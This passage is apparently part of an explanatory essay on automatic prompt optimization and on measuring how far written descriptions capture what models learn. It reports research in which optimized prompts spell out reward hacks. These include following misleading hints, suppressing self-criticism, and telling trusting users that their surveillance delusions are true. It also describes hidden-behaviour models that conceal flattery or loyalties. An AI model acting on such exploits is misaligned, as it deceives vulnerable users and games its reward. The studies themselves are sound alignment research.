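1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only a simple starting prompt, and runs the model with it on a few training tasks.
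2. A scoring program grades each attempt. Where possible it adds comments, such as a compiler's error message or a list of criteria the answer failed.
3. A second model, the optimizer, reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the comments. It works out which instructions helped or hurt and writes a new version.
4. The first model tries the same tasks with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.
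5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

A search that always rewrites the best prompt tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA therefore keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. If prompt A does best on three of four tasks and prompt B on the fourth, GEPA picks A for rewriting three quarters of the time and B one quarter, even if B's average is much lower. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

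Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The table shows scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
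| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, though barely on LiveBench-Math. The comparison measures efficiency more than the best result either method can reach, since Agrawal and colleagues mention that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

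The optimized prompts contain advice that a person can check. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search only named its inputs and output. The optimized version explains that the first search usually covers one part of the question and the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

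Prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

The search can also make a prompt worse. In 2026, other researchers gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own method, which tests explicit hypotheses about what is going wrong before rewriting the prompt, reached 87.57% from the same start.

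### Three rewards with a built-in flaw

Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, which is known as reward hacking. The exploit is then somewhere in the weights, where it is hard to find. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, used GEPA to find out whether an optimized prompt would state the exploit openly. They built three tasks with flawed rewards:

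- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice exam questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint if there is one and answering correctly if there isn't.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some users trust AI advice uncritically and others are sceptical. The model earns reward for agreeing with the trusting users' delusions.
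- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, such as ROCK → ROLL → DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its own links. Another model grades the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw can lower the score.

Each task has a proxy reward, which the optimizer tries to raise, and a true reward, which measures what the researchers actually want.

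One optimized prompt for the sycophancy task tells the model to look through the user's history and "determine the reality" from it. The table summarizes its instructions.

| | Sceptical user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the history | Consults doctors or lawyers, checks facts, follows regulations | Acts on advice without review, rejects outside opinions |
| What to tell the user | The suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake | The suspicion is true |
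| What to cite | Psychology, neuroscience, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, embedded technology, quantum mechanics |
| What to recommend | Therapy | Encryption or shielding |

The prompt includes sample answers about objects that track people. A sceptic hears that there is no scientific evidence that the tiles at home are tracking anyone, while a trusting user hears that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that a signal-blocking pouch might help.

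Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that don't contribute to the reward, such as this one's rules about bold type. A language model can then "sanitize" a prompt by deleting the instructions that describe the exploit. After both steps, the sycophancy prompt says little more than to tell users there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and suggest therapy. (The experiments tested the two steps separately.)

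The deletion removed the condition that limited these remaining instructions to sceptical users, so they now apply to everyone. That suits a task in which every user asks about something false or speculative, but it could give wrong answers on a different kind of data. For example, a user whose employer really was monitoring them would also be told that stress might explain it.

### What the prompts revealed and what deletion changed

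Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning to see which revealed exploits better. The trained models used the exploits about as often as the prompted ones. A significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently in all three tasks. In the sycophancy task, that reasoning only sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's delusion, and it very rarely mentioned that the answer depended on how trusting the user was.

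The choice of tasks favours the prompts, because the researchers deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without writing down any reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, so they are more likely to show up in the reasoning. Even for those tasks, an optimized prompt has the practical advantage of being a single text that someone can read in advance. Someone who monitors reasoning has to read it case by case and may never see a strategy that the model uses only on rare inputs.

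Sanitizing the prompts generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and made exploitation less frequent. Useful instructions, such as how to find the best answer or structure a response, mostly survived. Removing text because of its content therefore improved the model on a measure not used in the optimization. The researchers could measure this improvement because they had built the reward's flaws themselves. Developers who don't know what is wrong with their reward would have no true reward to check against.

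The prompts also contained information about the reward that was unrelated to exploits. In the sycophancy task, they often included a recommendation that sceptical users see a mental health professional. This matched a reward criterion for those users, that the answer suggest talking to a human. Developers could use such clues to repair a reward before training a model on it, for instance by removing accidental hints from exam questions.

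### Deletion as a veto

Deleting an instruction has the same effect as giving every text that contains it a prior of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of data can outweigh it. In the husky example, the snow rule's slightly better fit eventually outweighed the labellers' prior, but it could not have done so if they had deleted the rule.

However, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, plausibility guides the search from the start, whereas GEPA searches for reward alone and the developers apply their veto only afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best prompt combines an exploit with a few useful tips and scores 0.9, or 0.5 without the exploit. Another prompt has no exploit and much better tips, and scores 0.7. GEPA returns the first prompt, and deleting the exploit leaves the developers with 0.5. If the veto had applied throughout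 the search, they would have got 0.7. The bed classifier that relied on cats was an extreme case of this problem.

In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, a language model decided what to delete. They argue that a person could do this instead, because each run of GEPA produces only one prompt. Reviewing one prompt would be far less work than judging many candidate texts, which Barnes's plan requires, but people would have no say over the candidates that GEPA discarded.

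The two methods also reject hypotheses for different reasons. Barnes's scheme assumes that the labels in D are right and uses the prior to choose among explanations of them, whereas the sanitizing model's veto makes up for wrong labels. For example, "The rewarded answer is the one in the hint" accurately describes half the data in Hinted MMLU, and someone judging its plausibility after seeing a few examples ought to accept it. The sanitizing model deletes it because developers don't want a model to act on it.

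### Harmless-looking phrases

A veto works only if the reviewer can tell what an instruction will do. In a few cases, the sanitizing model deleted the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still caused it. One prompt for Hinted MMLU described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some of the hints were fake grading scripts, and the phrase made the model copy answers from them more often. In the sycophancy task, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Sample answers can also cause an exploit by demonstrating it without explaining it. Exploitation fell in these cases but didn't disappear. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such oddities.

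An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues suggests that some bad instructions would be hard to notice. They reversed GEPA's goal, so that it looked for prompt additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt includes the statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the world's longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most answers with a placeholder copied from the formatting instructions instead of its result. A person might delete the trivia as irrelevant, but would be unlikely to predict such a large effect.

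GEPA was searching for harmful text in that experiment, and Biddulph and Carroll never got a completely uninterpretable prompt from it. Optimizers that use gradients to choose individual tokens can produce random-looking strings that change a model's behaviour. A sentence about honey would not mislead a human reader, so this problem is smaller if the model that applies Z imitates people, but the models in these experiments were not trained to do that.

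A prompt can also leave out an exploit because the model needs no instruction to use it. In an early version of Word Chain, the model's task was to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA could gain little reward by adding an instruction to suppress it. To get honest behaviour at the start of optimization, the researchers had to change the task to request as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. An optimized prompt therefore describes how a particular model's behaviour has to change to earn more reward, and approving it does not mean approving everything the model will do with it.

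### When training the weights works better

In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may not have found the right words, since it makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

Reading examples of answers from a teacher, a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same task, helped GEPA's optimizer write better prompts, even when the teacher's reasoning was left out. These prompts partly closed the gap with the teacher. Developers could use the same method to study a model they have already trained. The network would do the learning, and the optimizer would put some of the result into words. This is similar to Barnes's hope that a text could describe the structure inside a network.

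On narrower tasks, written instructions can be competitive with training a model's weights. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turned 20 pairs of better and worse answers into a prompt. One model proposes principles that explain why people preferred the better answers. The system merges similar principles and tests them on other pairs, and another model turns those that pass into instructions. For comparison, Krishnan et al. trained a model's weights on up to about 1,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable.

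Answers written with the prompt beat DPO's in about 70% of comparisons judged by GLM-5.1, averaged across seven datasets. The win rate was lowest, at 53–58%, on a dataset of general requests to an AI assistant. In another evaluation on that dataset, the prompt scored 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected by chance, while DPO scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that preferences covering many unrelated kinds of request don't compress into a small set of rules.

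The win rates depend heavily on the judge. With Gemma as the judge, the same set-up won 29% of the comparisons on general requests instead of 58%. GLM-5.1 itself agreed with the known preferences only 60–70% of the time on three small samples. A more direct test is whether the principles help a judge predict which answer people preferred. They raised the judge's accuracy from 45.0% to 66.7% on secure and insecure code, but lowered it from 74.0% to 69.0% on technical questions and answers.

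The form of the instructions also mattered. The researchers tested the same kinds of principles in two forms, a paragraph describing a persona and a numbered list. With randomly chosen pairs, the paragraph won 69.8% of comparisons against DPO and the list won 46.6%, averaged over five datasets with Gemma as the judge. A person would presumably rate the two versions about equally plausible.

### Better prompts from wrong answers

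A higher score after prompt optimization doesn't prove that the new prompt contains anything learned from the data, even though the process looks like a search for a text that explains the data. In several popular methods, the optimizer's feedback is meant to act like a gradient. The optimizer describes how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and then rewrites the prompt. If the feedback did act like a gradient, training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse, and training for too long on a few examples should make it overfit them.

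In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 30 training questions for each of three tasks, which were expert-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced every correct training answer with a wrong one, which caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the tasks. After ten passes through the training questions, they found no sign of overfitting, and prompts trained on wrong answers did not lead the model to reproduce those answers.

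Asking the model to improve the prompt, without giving it any data, raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, although feedback from examples worked better on the arithmetic and the lying puzzles. Melcer and colleagues think the optimized prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short enough to finish, and seldom contain lessons from particular questions.

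The results come from one model and do not rule out smaller effects. In the main set-up, with 30 runs per condition, each test had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. That chance fell to 12% when the researchers also checked new prompts on a validation set, because they had only five runs. They did not test GEPA or other evolutionary methods.

In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, by contrast, the prompts clearly did pick up the flaws in the reward. One possible reason is that a hint or a user's history appears in the input and shows which answer will earn reward. Most of the wrong answers in Melcer and colleagues' experiments had no such cue. For the science questions, the wrong answer was always the option after the correct one, so the model could exploit this only by first working out the correct answer. Fitting the data is therefore better evidence that a text has captured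 a pattern in them when the same procedure fails on scrambled labels. Research on written hypotheses could use this control more often.

One of the best prompts for the lying puzzles contained a false rule. In these puzzles, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether a character is lying, and the correct answer is then "unknown". But according to the prompt, every puzzle has a definite answer and the model should never accept "unknown" prematurely. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with this rule had a clear effect on accuracy.

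The researchers traced the rule to a training puzzle where Claude had answered "unknown" for all three characters. A critic model wrongly stated that all three were telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The optimizer generalized this mistake into the new rule, which raised accuracy because Claude had been answering "unknown" far too often. Training on the correct answers usually produced prompts with gentler advice, such as to try several approaches first. This advice described the puzzles more accurately, but Claude often still gave up early.

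A person who knew the puzzles would reject the false rule, and accuracy would fall because the rule makes up for a weakness in the model that reads it. If the model that applies Z has habits that people don't share, the highest-scoring text may correct those habits with a false statement.

### The comparison with imitative generalization

Biddulph announced the paper online on 12 February 2026. One reader replied that it had "big similarities to imitative generalization". The reader considered imitative generalization promising in theory but underspecified, and said they didn't know of any empirical work on it. But in 2022 Christiano had already seen a lot of overlap between imitative generalization and a system that described differences between collections of text.

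The two comments are compatible if "empirical work" means experiments designed to study the proposal, since the earlier researchers mostly had other aims. The comments also concern different parts of the method. The 2022 system trained its verifier to imitate people's judgments, but the sentences it found were the end product. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, a reviewer can change the text before it controls how a model answers new questions. However, the model that follows the text was never trained to read it as a person would.

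## How much of what a model has learned a written description captures

When no optimized prompt earns as much reward as reinforcement learning, the text presumably leaves out something the model learned, but the gap in reward alone doesn't show how much. In his 2022 comment, Christiano suggested a measure. A service that trains classifiers could also return a hypothesis in plain language and report what share of the classifier's performance people would reproduce by relying on that hypothesis. A model would predict how people would answer. He thought this figure would already expose many bugs and spurious correlations, and guessed that it might be very close to 100% for systems mostly weaker than people.

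### Computing the share

Christiano gave no formula. A natural one compares accuracies after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

share = (A_text − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess)

In an invented example, a classifier sorts complaints, half of them urgent and half routine, and gets 90% right. People who follow a written description get 80% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the description captures 30/40, or 75%, of the classifier's improvement over guessing. Without subtracting the 50%, the share would be 80/90, or 89%, and even a useless description would score 50/90, or 56%.

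The readers may also know something about complaints before they see the description. If they get 70% right without it, the description closes only half of the gap to the classifier (10 of 20 points).

The share also doesn't show whether people and the classifier get the same complaints right. With accuracies of 80% and 90%, they could agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of complaints. A developer who wants to know what the classifier does, as well as how accurate it is, should also measure agreement.

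A high share on D may not hold on D′. Suppose a network labels every husky and greyhound in D correctly by detecting snow, while people who look for large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs get 95% right. The share is 90%. If D′ has every husky on grass and every greyhound on snow, the network gets everything wrong, the people still get 95% right, and the formula gives −90%. This is a good outcome for imitative generalization, since the text generalizes correctly. But the developer could infer almost nothing from the 90% on D about what the network had learned. Finding that out would require testing the text on photographs where the breed and the background suggest different labels.

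### Explaining single neurons

The largest early measurements of this kind concerned parts of a network. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token the model processes. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to describe and score every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and writes a short explanation, such as "color-related words".
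2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. This step is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Of 307,200 neurons, somewhat more than 1,000 reached 0.8, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A later sample of 400 neurons from the full set averaged 0.16, or less than 3% of the variance.

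Even the best explanations did badly in a stricter test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each explanation, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. The neurons responded to 64% of the words and phrases that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week but was inactive on "Thursday" in a test sentence.

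The test counts any activation above zero, while a correlation depends mostly on strong activations. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement. But Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" while its explanation claims it responds to "2000" and "2001". OpenAI scored each explanation on five excerpts with high activations and five random ones. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one of the random excerpts would reveal the mistake.

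They then tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a model reads "The year after 2023 is", but someone replaces some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. They tested GPT-2 XL on tasks that included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones.

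### What a score is worth without the explanation

Later studies mostly explain the features of sparse autoencoders, the networks that HypotheSAEs uses to find hypotheses. Their average scores look much better. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports mean simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for features of a small open model, depending on the collection of texts used. These scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the model, the features and the test excerpts all differ.

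The scores of individual features were also unstable. When the researchers drew a new random sample of examples from the same collection, the ten best-explained features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the explanations changed the simulation scores much less than resampling did. The average score can therefore be stable even when it is unclear which features the explanations describe well.

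Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some standard tests are easy to pass without any explanation. One widely used website stores short snippets of text, most centred on the token where the feature is most active. A rule that always predicts activation on the middle token got an average correlation of 0.73. A small model trained on these snippets without explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with explanations.

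When Chen cut the snippets at random positions in natural text, a commercial model scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among the features. So the explanations contain information, but 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variance. Chen concludes that a score is evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. This again corrects for guessing, but here the best guess may be much better than a coin flip. The results don't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

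### Compressing preferences into principles

Data on human preferences come closer to Christiano's measure. People choose the better of two AI answers, and developers often train a reward model, an opaque network, to predict their choices. As a written alternative, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches for the list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a model judges answers by them.

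A language model reads one choice at a time and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to all the choices, and the program keeps the principles with the highest number of right answers minus wrong ones. Removing this test hurt performance more than removing any other step.

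The hard part is finding data on which the principles could make a difference. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o's choices already closely matched people's without any principles, so even perfect principles could hardly have improved its score. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice. With principles learned from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without principles. With 324 training choices, the figures were 61% and 34%.

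This shows that a short text can overcome a model's own preferences, but the one used here was not the best possible. In the smaller run, a model that reversed each of its usual choices would have matched about 73%. By the corrected formula, the principles captured about 70% of what that reversal would have (16 of 23 points above chance). Telling the model to pick the worse answer might have worked better than giving it the whole list of principles.

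The results also depended on which model read the principles. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the reversed choices when given the same principles that worked for GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues call their lists a lossy compression of the data and add that several lists may explain the same choices equally well.

### Two thirds of a reward model

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, come closest to giving a percentage. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers people chose between. About four features are active for any pair, and a language model describes each feature in words. Across seven datasets, a simple regression on the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned for the same task. On average, the features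 achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance.

However, the regression uses the features' numerical activations, not their descriptions. The researchers tested the descriptions separately by having a model read each one and judge which answer showed the trait more. They kept a description if these judgments correlated significantly with the activations, which is a low bar. Predictions from the descriptions alone would probably fall short of 67%, and nobody asked people to make such predictions.

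The descriptions seem to reflect what people had in mind. Some annotators had written down why they preferred an answer, and 60% of 5,000 such reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

Even an accurate description of D can mislead on D′. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Someone who applied "people dislike answers about sustainability" to questions about the environment would probably predict the wrong winners.

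The percentage also depends on whether it is a share of everything a network represents or only of what helps predict people's choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model name 10 to 15 dimensions of preference in each of four domains, such as emotional depth for films. These dimensions covered only 14–17% of the variation in how a network represented moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for answers from AI models. Yet for dilemmas and films, they predicted people's choices at least as well as the same number of dimensions chosen to cover as much variation as possible. Most of what a network represents about two films may have no bearing on which one a person picks.

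They also let participants correct the model's written inferences about their taste. In one version of the film experiment, people could only confirm or remove each inference. This did not make the predictions more accurate (the estimated change was −0.7 points), but people clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. So people's approval of a description is a poor substitute for measuring how well it predicts.

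### Models that report what they learned

These methods all describe a model or dataset from outside, but a trained model might be able to state what it has learned. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and a hidden city labelled with a code such as "City 50337". No training example named the hidden city or gave its distance from anywhere within 2,000 kilometres. When asked afterwards which city it was, with no examples in the prompt, the model named the right one 56% of the time.

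In another task, each training example contained three input-output pairs from one of two unnamed functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. The model learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly. But when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did only somewhat better than chance. These functions are easy to put into words, and the model only had to recognize them, so the limits of language can't explain the poor result.

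In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained models to describe their own learned behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, giving each one known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. Then they trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The same adapter can be added to other models fine-tuned from the same original.

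One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten guesses was correct.

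The reports were incomplete and often wrong. One model had learned 52 behaviours, all with the aim of scoring well with reward models. Its reports included 16 of the behaviours but not the aim. Models with no implanted behaviour tended to describe behaviours from the adapter's training data. Shenoy and colleagues could recognize these errors because they knew what the models had been trained to do.

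Unlike a background hypothesis, a self-report has not been selected for how well it predicts the data. Some reports are easy to check. If a model reports that City 50337 is Paris, anyone with a map can compare the distances in D with those from Paris. A report that a model flatters its users would be harder to check. People could read it, predict the model's answers to new questions, and compare their predictions with the real answers. This test would give a share like Christiano's and penalize a true report that leaves out most of what the model does. In imitative generalization, self-reports would be most useful as a source of candidate texts.

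### Polanyi's argument

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he gave a rule for keeping a bicycle upright, but knowing it doesn't enable anyone to ride. The rule is to steer into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of imbalance and the speed.

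If the argument applies to neural networks, some of what they learn will never appear in any Z. But the two examples raise different problems. In the face example, the person who has the knowledge can't describe it. This matters less for imitative generalization, because a separate search proposes the texts, which are then tested against the data. Polanyi mentioned that the police could help witnesses convey a face by having them choose from pictures of noses, eyes and other features, although he thought the matching still relied on knowledge the witnesses couldn't express.

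Riding a bicycle is a harder case because a description exists but the reader can't use it. Similarly, GPT-4 in 2023 could not use its own correct grammars to translate. Practice might help, but then some of the reader's knowledge would come from the practice rather than the text.

Anyone could write down a network's knowledge by printing its weights. The more important question is whether it can be written as text that a person can read and apply, perhaps with AI help, and the answer probably varies by subject. OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts people don't understand or have no words for, but low explanation scores alone don't show that such neurons are common.

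### Telling the causes of a low score apart

A description can score badly because the proposer missed something it could have written, because the description is too short, or because the content is hard to put into words. A different reader is worth trying first, since Findeis and colleagues' principles would have looked worthless with GPT-3.5 as the reader. After that, each cause needs its own experiment.

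| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposer | Who writes the description, at the same length | A better writer gets a higher score |
| Description too short | The length limit, with the same writer | The score keeps rising with length |
| Content that resists words | Whether readers get the best long description or labelled examples | Longer texts and better writers stop helping, but readers still learn more from examples |

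There is good evidence that weak proposers cause part of the problem. OpenAI got higher scores by using more capable explainers, and by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations, though people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. For two of the hidden behaviours, direct questioning had never produced a correct description, but with an adapter, 22% and 26% of answers were correct. Even adding a single direction to the network's activations worked reasonably well, so the network apparently already contained the information. In the Qwen3 family, correct reports of behaviours held out from training rose from 38% in the smallest model tested to 77% in the largest.

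The length of a description also affects how much it captures, at least for neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that many neurons in OpenAI's study responded to five or six unrelated things, which a short phrase can't cover. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a method for image networks that finds several roles for one neuron scored more than three times as high in simulation as earlier explanations did. Sometimes a few more words would be enough, as in the example from EleutherAI, a research group, of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and simulation scoring tends not to penalize that kind of error much.

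Movva and colleagues found that using more features to predict preferences, or more active ones per pair, gave repetitive features and barely improved the predictions, so adding features of the same kind doesn't seem to help. The features achieved 84% of the improvement over chance that the full embeddings allowed, and 67% of the reward model's, which means the embeddings allowed only about 80% of the reward model's improvement. These figures suggest that, of the 33 points separating the features from the reward model, about 20 were already missing from the embeddings and 13 were lost when the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to a few features. None of this loss occurred in putting the features into words, so it isn't evidence that people's preferences are hard to describe.

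The evidence that some of what a model learns is hard to put into words is weaker. Li and colleagues' direct-prediction network solved many grid puzzles that its program-writing counterpart could not, but no person tried to solve those puzzles from an English description. A proper test would give one group of people the best long text anyone could produce and another group labelled examples, allow both groups the same amount of time, and compare their answers on new cases. If the examples worked better, Z might need to include pictures or worked cases as well as sentences. If neither group came close to the network's accuracy, people might be unable to learn what the network learned in that time by any means.
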